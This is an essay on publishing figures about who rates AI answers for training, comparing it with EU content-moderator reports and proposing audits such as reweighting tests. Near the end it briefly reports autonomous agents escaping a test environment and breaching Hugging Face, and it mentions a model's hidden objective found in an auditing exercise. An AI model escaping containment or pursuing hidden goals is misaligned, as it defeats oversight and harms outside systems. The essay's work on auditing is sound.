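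The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, and some of the model's answers full of goblins ended up among the sample answers for later training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. It doesn't mention human raters in its explanation, so figures on their nationality would probably not have helped find the cause. For "delve", the equivalent evidence would be the scores that ChatGPT's reward model gave to otherwise similar answers with and without the word. If the answers with "delve" scored higher, sorting the underlying ratings by country could show whether Nigerian raters were responsible.

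## When a published figure can hold a lab to account

OpenAI could trace "goblin" to its source because it could examine its own reward scores. Outsiders who have only a composition figure can't do that, but they may still be able to use the figure to make a lab explain itself. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three gaps that stop rules on disclosing AI training data from working:

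- **Specification gap.** The rule asks for information that doesn't serve the rule's purpose.
- **Enforcement gap.** Nobody makes companies comply or checks that what they publish is true.
- **Impact gap.** Companies publish accurate information and carry on as before.

Their paper mentions raters only briefly, but all three gaps can affect rater figures.

### What composition figures are good for

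Figures on rater composition suit some aims much better than others. Shen and colleagues conclude that to check whether training data represent society, an auditor needs all of the data or a large random sample of it. They add that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give some views extra weight during training. A lab's 60/40 split is therefore the wrong figure to publish as reassurance about output bias.

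The same kind of figure is much better at showing which groups are missing. A group with no raters supplies no ratings, however unevenly the raters share the work. If a lab offers its chatbot in Swahili but has no raters who read Swahili, its raters can't have checked the Swahili answers except in translation.

A lab with only English-speaking raters could have had them check translations, but that isn't equivalent to using native speakers. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of translated posts differently from native speakers. Outsiders also need a complete count of the raters to hold a lab to account, and OpenAI's survey of the InstructGPT contractors did not cover all of them.

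Outsiders can also compare figures on the makeup of a lab's raters with the lab's own claims. Those claims can serve as a standard where no outside body has set one, as with the 60/40 split. If a lab advertises feedback from people all over the world but nine in ten of its raters live in two countries, a journalist can ask it to explain the discrepancy without needing a theory of how ratings affect answers.

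Figures on raters' locations also help people who investigate working conditions. Shen and colleagues cite reporting that Kenyan workers labelled traumatic material for large AI companies without job security. A union or labour inspector can use a count of raters by country to decide where to investigate, though the count doesn't show pay or hours.

Finally, who the lab consults can matter even if it doesn't affect the model. A jury system that excluded women would be objectionable even if every verdict stayed the same. If a lab gives its raters authority, in Coyne's sense, the people it leaves out have a similar complaint, and a figure on who the raters are is direct evidence for it.

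### Who could show that a figure was false

Campaigners often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, which Shen and colleagues consider a discouraging precedent. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for food labels, later abandoned random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

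Figures about raters are harder to check than the vitamin content of juice. A laboratory can measure the vitamins, but no test of a finished model reveals how old its raters were or where they lived. Shen and colleagues make the same point about workers' pay, and suggest that the push to check such claims may have to come from workers or vendors who know they are false.

How much those people can expose depends on the type of claim. One rater in Kenya can disprove a claim that the lab has no raters there, and one rater earning less than $15 an hour can disprove a claim that all of them earn at least that much. No single rater can disprove the 60/40 split, because each knows only a few colleagues. A vendor knows its own workforce but not those of the lab's other vendors, and it risks losing a customer if it complains. A regulator that wanted to rely on complaints would do better to require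 absolute statements than percentages, and would have to protect the people who came forward.

A true figure may still have little effect on the lab's conduct. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame: after American food companies had to declare it as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. A lab that wanted to look international could similarly list 80 countries, with only two or three raters in most of them.

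Public pressure also requires an audience that understands the figure and customers who have an alternative to the lab. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them for everyone else. If all the leading labs bought ratings from the same vendors, a customer who disliked one lab's pool of raters would gain nothing by switching.

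### Europe's figures on content moderators

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires something similar of social media companies whose platforms reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these "very large online platforms" to report at least every six months on their content moderators, the people who decide whether posts break the law or the platform's rules. The reports must give the number of moderators for each official EU language, describe their qualifications, language skills and training, and include indicators of accuracy for each language.

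TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, according to Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. That was 67 more than in its previous report, but there were still none for Maltese or Irish. X reported one moderator each for Croatian, Dutch, Latvian and Polish, according to the Daily Dot, although it had 14 million users in Poland. X also reported that English was the primary language of all 2,294 of its moderators. That may have been a mistake, or the moderators for other languages may have been fluent in English as well.

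#### What researchers did with the numbers

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six companies' reports from 2023 and 2024. Three of the companies had large gaps in language coverage. The table shows how many of these three companies' EU users had no moderator for their national language, based on figures in The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*.

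| Platform | Users without a moderator for their national language | Share of the platform's EU users |
|---|---|---|
| X | 16 million | 14% |
| LinkedIn | 8 million | 16% |
| Snapchat | 7 million | 7% |

People don't always post in their national language, so these figures overstate how much writing lacked a suitable moderator. In the countries where X had gaps, an average of 31% of tweets were in the language that lacked moderators. The researchers also treated any EU language missing from a platform's report as having no moderators.

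The researchers estimated how much people posted in each language on X and YouTube, using a full day of tweets and a random sample of videos. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube, but only 7.5% as many on X. This comparison was possible because tweets and videos are public. Outsiders can't make a similar comparison for a lab, because they don't know how many answers its raters judged in each language. The researchers also warned that comparing languages with English doesn't show whether English had enough moderators.

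In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and moderators review those at the top. With the staffing that X reported, the simulated moderators prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech across six languages. They made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

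The simulation assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so real moderators might do better. By its estimate, preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, whereas the maximum fine under Britain's online safety law is 10%. A headcount is much more useful to outsiders when it is published with this kind of information.

But the headcounts would have been a poor guide to what the company did with hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets directly and found that about 80% were still online five months after people posted them. They found no link between a tweet's language and its chance of removal, though their test could detect only large differences. The staffing figures also come from about a year after the tweets, when the company had a new owner.

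Figures on human moderators also leave out most moderation decisions. *Trading nuance for scale?* analyses 439 million decisions by eight very large platforms and finds that software made the vast majority of them. If a lab used AI judges for most of its ratings, figures on its human raters would likewise leave out most of the ratings.

#### What regulators did with them

X's March 2024 report showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since October and now covered seven EU languages, down from eleven. In May the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest services, demanded details and internal documents. According to the Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024), X had nine days to answer the questions about its moderators and could be fined for misleading replies.

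Here a published figure came close to what Bovens means by accountability, because a regulator had the job of reading it and the power to ask questions and impose penalties. The Commission had already opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, though, so the figure did not start the process.

There is also no good evidence that X suffered for cutting moderators. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted its proposals for fixing the infringements in July 2026. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* describes the fine as a penalty for breaching transparency rules, so it doesn't show that X was punished for having too few moderators. The United States has joined an attempt to overturn the fine.

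In a more recent case, the European Commission made a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites millions of such advertisements, with billions of views, and suggests better training and resources for human reviewers among the possible remedies. The Commission identified the problem from what users saw, then suggested staffing changes as a way to fix it. A regulator of AI labs could likewise measure output bias first and then ask about raters.

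The reports have not clearly improved staffing. TikTok's staffing gaps in Maltese and Irish persisted after an earlier report showed them, and The Media Leader reports that both Meta and TikTok later moved to reduce human moderation. The published figures can't show whether the cuts would have been deeper without the law.

#### Checking the reports

The DSA also requires very large services to pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta (*Beyond Self-Reporting*, 2026) examined the audit reports of 19 services and found significant discrepancies in how the services carried out their transparency duties. Zornetta concludes that mandatory disclosure is not reliable unless someone verifies it.

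Auditors paid by the company they audit may also hesitate to criticise it. X hired a different firm after its first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for the change, but it may still make other auditors more cautious.

The EU has been more successful at making reports comparable. Platforms used different formats and categories until early 2026, when the first reports to follow a common machine-readable template appeared, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires each report from a very large service to cover a fixed six-month period, and every version to stay public for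 at least five years. If AI labs had to follow similar rules, they could not pick the most flattering day to count their raters, or replace an embarrassing figure without leaving the original public.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. But Article 42's duty to report on moderators covers very large platforms, not search engines. Even if it applied to ChatGPT, it would probably not cover the people who rate answers for training, since they don't moderate what users post.

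### How labs can make a figure look good

A lab that decides which rater traits to publish can leave out the unflattering ones. Suppose it has data on six traits, such as sex, age and education, and each has a one-in-four chance of looking balanced. If the six are independent, there is about an 82% chance that at least one looks balanced. The lab can then publish only that trait without stating anything false. Someone outside the lab can prevent this by choosing the categories in advance, as in the EU's template.

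The lab can also recruit people just to improve the figure. Suppose it has 1,000 raters, 40% of them from group B, and each has given 100 ratings, so B has also supplied 40% of the ratings. The lab then hires another 200 members of B and has each of them give only five ratings. B now makes up half of the raters, but its share of the ratings has risen only from 40% to 40.6%.

These tricks work because people tend to take a balanced pool of raters as a sign of a balanced model. Shen and colleagues cite a critic of "transparency-washing", in which disclosure creates the illusion of change. The public might be less suspicious of a model after reading that half its raters were liberal and half were conservative, even if the lab gave all of them a rubric that favoured one side.

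A figure showing that most raters came from one country could also lead people to wrongly blame those raters for faults that came from the lab's decisions about the base model or the rubric. People have similarly attributed models' use of "delve" to Nigerian workers on thin evidence.

### Raters' privacy

A detailed demographic breakdown of a lab's raters can identify individual people. A table that divided raters by 20 countries, two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and three political leanings would have 2,400 cells. With 1,000 raters, most of the cells would be empty and many of the others would contain one person. Someone who knew a rater's country, sex, age and education could often look up that rater's politics.

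Separate totals for each trait are safer, but comparing successive reports can still reveal an individual rater's traits. Suppose a lab reports 40 raters in June, including one Pole and twelve conservatives, and 39 raters in December, with no Poles and eleven conservatives. If nobody else joined or left, anyone who knew the Polish rater can tell that they are conservative. Keeping old reports public helps outsiders follow changes, but it also makes this kind of subtraction easier.

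The risk is greatest for the traits that most interest the public. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Consent is doubtful if raters fear they would lose work by refusing. The regulation does not give sex, age or education this protection, so labs with raters in the EU can collect data on age far more easily than data on political opinions.

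Fully anonymous surveys fall outside the regulation, but the lab can't link the answers to anyone's ratings, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's InstructGPT survey.

### Coarse categories and confidential reports

A lab can protect raters by publishing coarser figures, such as regions instead of countries, or "fewer than ten" for every count below ten. The second rule would have hidden most of what people learned from X's report, because a language with one moderator, or none, would look the same as a language with nine. A lab could avoid part of this problem by always publishing zeros. A zero for a language identifies nobody, although a zero for supporters of a political party would reveal something about everyone in the pool.

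Another way is to give the sensitive figures only to a regulator. The DSA already allows this for reports on risks and audits. A very large service may remove confidential information from the public versions, but it must send the authorities the complete ones and explain why it removed anything. A regulator with complete rater figures could check whether the lab had published only the flattering ones and ask questions that the public has no power to ask.

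However, raters and vendors can't contradict a confidential figure, and they may be the only people who know it is false. It would therefore make sense to divide the disclosure according to who can check it. Labs could publish the number of raters for each country and language, including those with none, because workers can dispute these numbers and a rater's country and language are seldom secret among colleagues. Figures on politics, ethnicity and sexual orientation could go to a regulator, along with evidence of how the lab collected them.

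## Disclosures that would tell an auditor more

A regulator with complete and accurate figures on a lab's raters still wouldn't know how they rated anything, what the lab told them to reward, or what it did with their ratings. Other records would show this more directly. The table compares eight kinds of disclosure. The costs and risks are rough judgements and would vary between labs.

| Disclosure | Question it answers | Cost to the lab | Risk to raters | How an auditor could check it |
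|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, with dated changes | What did the lab tell raters to reward, and when? | Low, though rivals can copy them | Almost none | Compare them with raters' and vendors' copies |
| Shares of ratings by group and task | Whose judgements went into training? | Low if the lab keeps good records | Low for large groups | Compare them with vendors' invoices |
| Agreement and drift | How consistent were the ratings? | Moderate, because people must rate some items again | Low | Recompute them from a sample of ratings |
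| Rules for combining ratings | What happened when raters disagreed? | Low, though they reveal part of the method | None | Apply them to a sample and compare the results |
| Human and AI shares of feedback | How much of the rating did people do? | Low, but commercially sensitive | None | Inspect training records |
| Disaggregated ratings | Would a different pool have chosen differently? | High | High | Draw a random sample and compare totals with payments |
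| Queries to the reward model | What did training reward? | Moderate, because others could exploit the scores | None | Confirm that the lab used this version in training |
| Tests of the finished model | Does the product lean? | Very low | None | Repeat the test |

### What tests of the finished model leave open

Testing a model's lean directly has advantages over relying on figures on the makeup of a lab's rater pool. The model's outputs are evidence about the actual product, and the same test works on models that labs built in different ways. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs, is the minimum for an informative audit. If an auditor can measure lean this way, disclosures about how the lab made the model may seem unnecessary.

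Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model's internals they could see. More queries and larger networks improved estimates of the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups more than deeper access did. The audited models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the result may not hold for chatbots. But an auditor who only wants to measure a model's lean should probably ask for more queries before asking for its internals.

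In another task, however, the simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting this. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying problem.

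Even an accurate, honestly run test doesn't identify the cause of a lean. If the hypothetical lab's model recommends a higher minimum wage 80% of the time, the cause could be the base model, the raters, one sentence in the rubric or an AI judge. Each calls for a different remedy. Hiring more members of group B, for example, would achieve little if the rubric were responsible. The lab could try remedies one at a time and retest after each, but an outsider can't make it do so and can't tell which remedies it has tried.

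Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing exercise in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query the model. Only the first team discovered the model's hidden objective. This is just one exercise, but it fits the general point that a model's outputs are better evidence of what it does than of why it does it.

Records of the ratings can also help auditors choose topics to test, including some they might otherwise miss. For example, a large gap between the groups' ratings on pensions would give an auditor a reason to test the model on that topic.

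### Records that cost little to publish

Outsiders have already learned more from leaked and published rubrics than from headcounts, and dates would make the rubrics more useful. If a model's answers changed in June, and the lab had rewritten its rule on balance in May but kept the same raters, an auditor would know to examine the rule change first. Raters who had worked from a rubric could also notice if the published version was different.

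Shares of ratings are more informative than shares of people, but a lab needs to break them down by task. If ratings of political answers made up 5% of a lab's total and the lab assigned them all to group B, group A could still supply 60% of the ratings overall. An outsider who saw only the overall figure would then suspect the wrong group of influencing the model's political answers.

A lab could disclose its rule for combining ratings in one sentence, such as "five raters judged each pair and we kept the majority's choice". In Ali and colleagues' experiment, changing this rule affected the models more than changing the group of raters did. Shen and colleagues note that no current transparency requirement covers any extra weight that the training algorithm itself gives to some views.

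The lab could also state, for each task, what share of the ratings came from AI judges. If AI judges supplied 90% of the ratings of political answers, an auditor should read the judges' instructions before studying the human raters. The lab would need to disclose whose ratings it used to train the judges, too.

To measure drift, a lab could have raters judge the same 200 pairs of answers every few months. If the share of raters' choices favoring recommendations over two-sided answers rose from 50% to 60% on those pairs, the rise could not be due to better answers. The auditor could then check whether the rubric, the makeup of the rater pool or the raters' habits had changed.

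Agreement figures would be more useful if the lab also reported them for each group of raters. In Ali and colleagues' data, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. It was 0.38 among women and the same among men. All of these values are far below 1 (perfect agreement), so an outsider would have good reason not to treat conservatives, or women, as sharing a single view.

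### A reweighting test

Disaggregated ratings list each rater's judgements under a pseudonymous identifier. If the records also include the raters' groups, an auditor can run a reweighting test, recomputing the results for a different mix of groups to see whether they change.

Suppose that the lab's records show that members of A preferred the minimum wage recommendation to the two-sided answer 62% of the time, and members of B did so 48% of the time. If A supplied 60% of the ratings, the overall preference for the recommendation is

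0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 48% = 56.4%

If A had supplied some other share *p* of the ratings, the result would be

48% + *p* × 14 percentage points

This falls below 50% only if *p* is less than 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%. The recommendation would still have won with a 50/50, 40/60 or even 20/80 pool, so the lab could rebut a claim that it won only because A outnumbered B.

The 60/40 figure alone could not settle that argument. If the groups' rates had been 70% and 30%, the overall result would have been 54%, close to 56.4%. With those rates, however, a pool split equally between the groups would have tied, and any pool with a majority from B would have chosen the two-sided answer.

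The 14% threshold is an estimate because it depends on which members of each group happened to rate the answers. If B's 48% came from 100 people who each judged the pair once, its standard error would be about 5 percentage points. In the table, A's rate stays at 62% and B's varies within a plausible range.

| B's true rate | Result with a 60/40 pool | A's share below which the two-sided answer wins |
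|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53.2% | 45% |
| 44% | 54.8% | 33% |
| 48% | 56.4% | 14% |
| 52% | 58.0% | None |

An auditor should therefore report a range for the threshold. Repeating the test for each topic would also be sensible. A finding such as "Changing the pool from 60/40 to 40/60 would reverse the winner on 3% of prompts, mostly about immigration" would be much more useful than any statistic about the raters themselves.

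Reweighting can't supply opinions that nobody in the pool expressed. If the lab hired no members of a third group, it has no ratings from that group to give more weight. Reweighting also assumes that the members of B whom the lab hired are typical of B, which may be false if the lab screened applicants for agreement with its staff.

Uneven workloads cause a further problem. In the earlier example of a pool with 50 heavy contributors, ten people supplied more than half of A's ratings. If an auditor reweighted the data to give A 60% of the weight, those ten would account for about a third of the result, and the auditor might mistake their personal habits for the group's views.

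Petrova and colleagues compared 28 chatbots, reweighting participants' choices to match American and British census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best by this measure. Younger Americans preferred a different chatbot, so the overall winner may not be every group's favourite. The statistical model adds together separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference that only older conservatives had.

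### Why a full test needs retraining

The recommendation gets most of the ratings with either a 60/40 or a 40/60 pool, but the lab may get a different model from each. With the 60/40 pool, the recommendation gets 56.4% of the ratings, and its reward is 0.26 higher than the other answer's. With the 40/60 pool, it gets 53.6%, and its reward is 0.14 higher. If the model gave both answers equally often before tuning and β, which sets how strongly training follows the reward, is 5, the training formula predicts that the model would recommend an increase 78% of the time after training with the first pool and 67% with the second.

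That prediction still assumes that training works as the formula describes. A reweighting test on Ali and colleagues' data would have predicted the wrong direction of change, because models trained on ratings from the groups that gave higher marks for emotional awareness scored lower on it.

A full test would require tuning two copies of the same starting model with identical settings, changing only the weight of each group's ratings. It would also require tuning some copies on random halves of the same pool, to show how much two models can differ by chance. The auditor would then test all the copies on the behaviour in dispute. Testing a different behaviour as a proxy might miss the effect. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, tuning on women's instead of men's toxicity ratings changed the models' toxicity but had no detectable effect on their emotional awareness.

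Retraining a large commercial model several times would be expensive. It would be cheaper to retrain only the reward model and compare how the versions score the same answers. An auditor could also query the lab's existing reward model with pairs of answers that differ only in their conclusions. If, for example, it consistently gave higher scores to answers in favour of raising the minimum wage, training probably encouraged that position.

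Such a query would not show that the raters were responsible. Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in how ten reward models ranked words. Retraining from the same base model on differently weighted ratings would help separate the raters' influence from the base model's.

If the lab trained without a separate reward model, an auditor could instead use the scores implied by the differences between the starting and tuned versions. The largest differences can come from words that neither version would ever use, so Christian and colleagues gave more weight to words that at least one version was likely to use. They tested this measure by tuning a small model to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. Auditors could test their own tools similarly, by planting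 a known bias and seeing whether they can find it.

### What researchers have learned from open datasets

Two public datasets show what outsiders can do with disaggregated ratings. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers 8,011 conversations and links the ratings of 1,500 people to profiles that include their age, education, religion, country and description of their own values. Community Alignment, which Meta released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

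Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to study who benefits when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their American and British samples, found the model each panel rated highest, and measured how much the wider population liked it. They also tried panels of 100 that were all male, all white or all aged 45 or over.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly, so the number of raters mattered as well as their backgrounds. Panels from a single group also tended to choose models that were worse for everyone else. In the American sample, all-white panels seemed to choose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but worse ones for people who were not white, which an auditor who looked only at the overall average would have missed.

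No choice of model would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the few they saw. But the experiment was about choosing between finished models, and a panel whose ratings train a new model might have a different effect.

PRISM is less suitable for the reweighting test because participants wrote their own prompts and usually only one person judged each set of answers. If members of A and B gave different ratings, they might have been judging answers to different prompts. The researchers partly addressed this problem by finding groups of nearly identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

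Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can compare ratings of the same answers. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a person's habits from a group's. People explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons. An auditor could use these explanations to find out whether someone rejected an answer for its politics or its length.

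Anthropic's older public dataset has 169,352 comparisons, many more than PRISM, but it doesn't show which rater made each one. Outsiders can study the raters' overall preferences, but they can't reweight the comparisons by group or check whether a few people made most of them.

Work on Community Alignment also gives labs a reason to disclose how they generated the answers that raters compared. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values. When they instructed the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. If the hypothetical lab never offered an answer that opposed raising the minimum wage, and many members of B would have preferred one, the 48% figure would be weak evidence of their views on the policy.

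### What reporting templates cover

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard set of questions for documenting datasets built with crowdworkers. The questions cover the exact instructions, any combined statistics on the workers' backgrounds, patterns of disagreement and how individual judgements became final labels. They also cover whether the workers included people from communities that the resulting model might affect, and whether workers can later withdraw their data.

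Their invented example shows why such explanations matter. A team recruits people who have experienced online harassment to label 20,000 tweets, and rejects anyone who fails to mark certain tweets as toxic. The resulting pool contains an unusually large proportion of women and people of colour. An outsider who saw only the demographics might attribute strict labels to the workers' sex or race, but the documentation shows that the team selected people for relevant experience and a shared minimum standard.

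None of the questions covers how many judgements each person or group supplied, which is the main omission for auditing bias. The answers are also free text, so datasets are hard to compare.

Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template*, a draft the non-profit released for public comment, focuses more on working conditions. Its questions cover pay, contracts, communication with workers and support for those who see traumatic material. Companies would also report where their workers live and what percentages they employ directly and through contractors, service providers and online platforms.

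A lab could answer every question in the template without publishing its rubric or anything about the results of the ratings. That is reasonable for a form about labour, and a union would probably find the template more useful than *CrowdWorkSheets*. But a completed template would not provide evidence about bias.

### How much access an auditor needs

Shen and colleagues divide disclosures about training data into levels, from written descriptions to the complete data. The last column of the table applies their levels to ratings.

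| Level | What outsiders receive | What this could mean for ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the dataset | The number of ratings, the AI share and the rules for combining them |
| 1b | A description of how people produced the data | Composition figures, vendors and pay |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about whether an item is in the data | Whether raters judged a particular pair of answers |
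| 2b | Part of the data | A random sample of disaggregated ratings |
| 2c | All of the data | Every rating that the lab used |

Composition figures are at level 1b, but a reweighting test requires level 2b. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because a lab that drew its own could leave out the most embarrassing topics. It would be best to sample whole prompts, with every rating each one received, so the auditor could also reproduce the lab's majority votes. Full retraining requires level 2c and the starting model.

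Auditors can check that a lab used the data it disclosed more easily than they can check that it disclosed everything. Shen and colleagues explain that auditors can test whether the disclosed data was used by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to it with those it assigns to similar data from elsewhere, but have no comparable test for omissions unless they know what to look for. Payment records could help reveal missing ratings. If vendors billed the lab for 100,000 ratings and the auditor received 80,000, the lab would have to explain what happened to the other 20,000. It might have discarded them for poor quality, and the auditor could ask to see them.

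Casper and colleagues use "white-box" for full access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" for access to documents, code, training data and internal test results. By this definition, an auditor with white-box access could still have no rubric or ratings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, so a lab that promises "white-box access" should specify whether it includes the ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals, training data and internal evaluations as highly limited, and notes that even access to outputs depends on the developer's discretion.

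#### Keeping the records secure

Labs can reasonably object that disaggregated ratings are commercially valuable and contain personal information. Pseudonyms offer only limited protection. Kirk and colleagues checked PRISM for identifying details and prohibited users from trying to identify participants, but acknowledge that risks remain. Their participants had agreed to take part in research, whereas a lab's raters may not have expected anyone outside the company to examine their politics alongside their work.

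Casper and colleagues recommend combining technical, physical and legal safeguards for sensitive audits. The lab could keep the rating records on its own computers and let the auditor analyze them there without copying them. The auditor could work in a secure room, sign a contract with penalties for identifying raters, and take away only results for large groups. The reweighting test suits this arrangement because its result is a few percentages.

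But security arrangements can also limit what an auditor finds. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An audit of ratings under similar terms might protect the lab more than the raters. The auditor should be able to choose the topics and publish the group results, and the lab should be able to delete only details that could identify someone or reveal a genuine trade secret.

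### Simulated raters are a poor substitute

A lab might try to avoid the privacy problem by having an AI model imitate raters from different groups, which would put no real person's records at risk. It could prompt the model to rate answers as a Black woman or a man with a degree would, collect as many ratings as it liked, and estimate how another pool of raters would have judged those answers.

The evidence so far is discouraging. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models against 43,402 ratings by 971 people of the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. It scored how closely the spread of each model's ratings matched the spread of each demographic group's, from 0 (as different as possible) to 1 (identical).

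Without a demographic profile, the models matched white and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile made little difference on average to instruction-tuned models, but the direction of the effect varied by group. Profiles of white people and men brought the models slightly closer to those groups. A profile of a Black person made them less like real Black raters, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest drop was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness.

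The models seemed to follow stereotypes. Women's offensiveness ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but a profile telling a tuned model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters gave offensiveness ratings 0.052 higher than average, but the profile for a Black rater raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Larger models were no better at using the profiles. Base models did benefit from them, although their ratings were less accurate to begin with.

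The harm depended on the task, and no minority group was harmed on the politeness task. The offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, which Maurer and colleagues found had too few raters to establish how groups differ. Occhipinti and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the models' results, not the human raters, so the margins don't account for the small number of raters. The study is therefore better evidence that the models failed to match these particular Black raters than that they misjudge Black Americans in general.

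For *Whose View of Safety?*, researchers had a small model rate the safety of AI-generated images. Giving the model demographic profiles raised the correlation between its ratings and real people's from 0.024 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. The improvement was inconsistent, and 0.23 is still too weak to support conclusions about how a group would have rated a lab's answers.

Simulation also can't remove the need for real ratings, because an auditor would need them to check whether the simulation was accurate. A lab would be most tempted to simulate a group when it has no raters from that group, but then it has no real ratings to check the simulation against.
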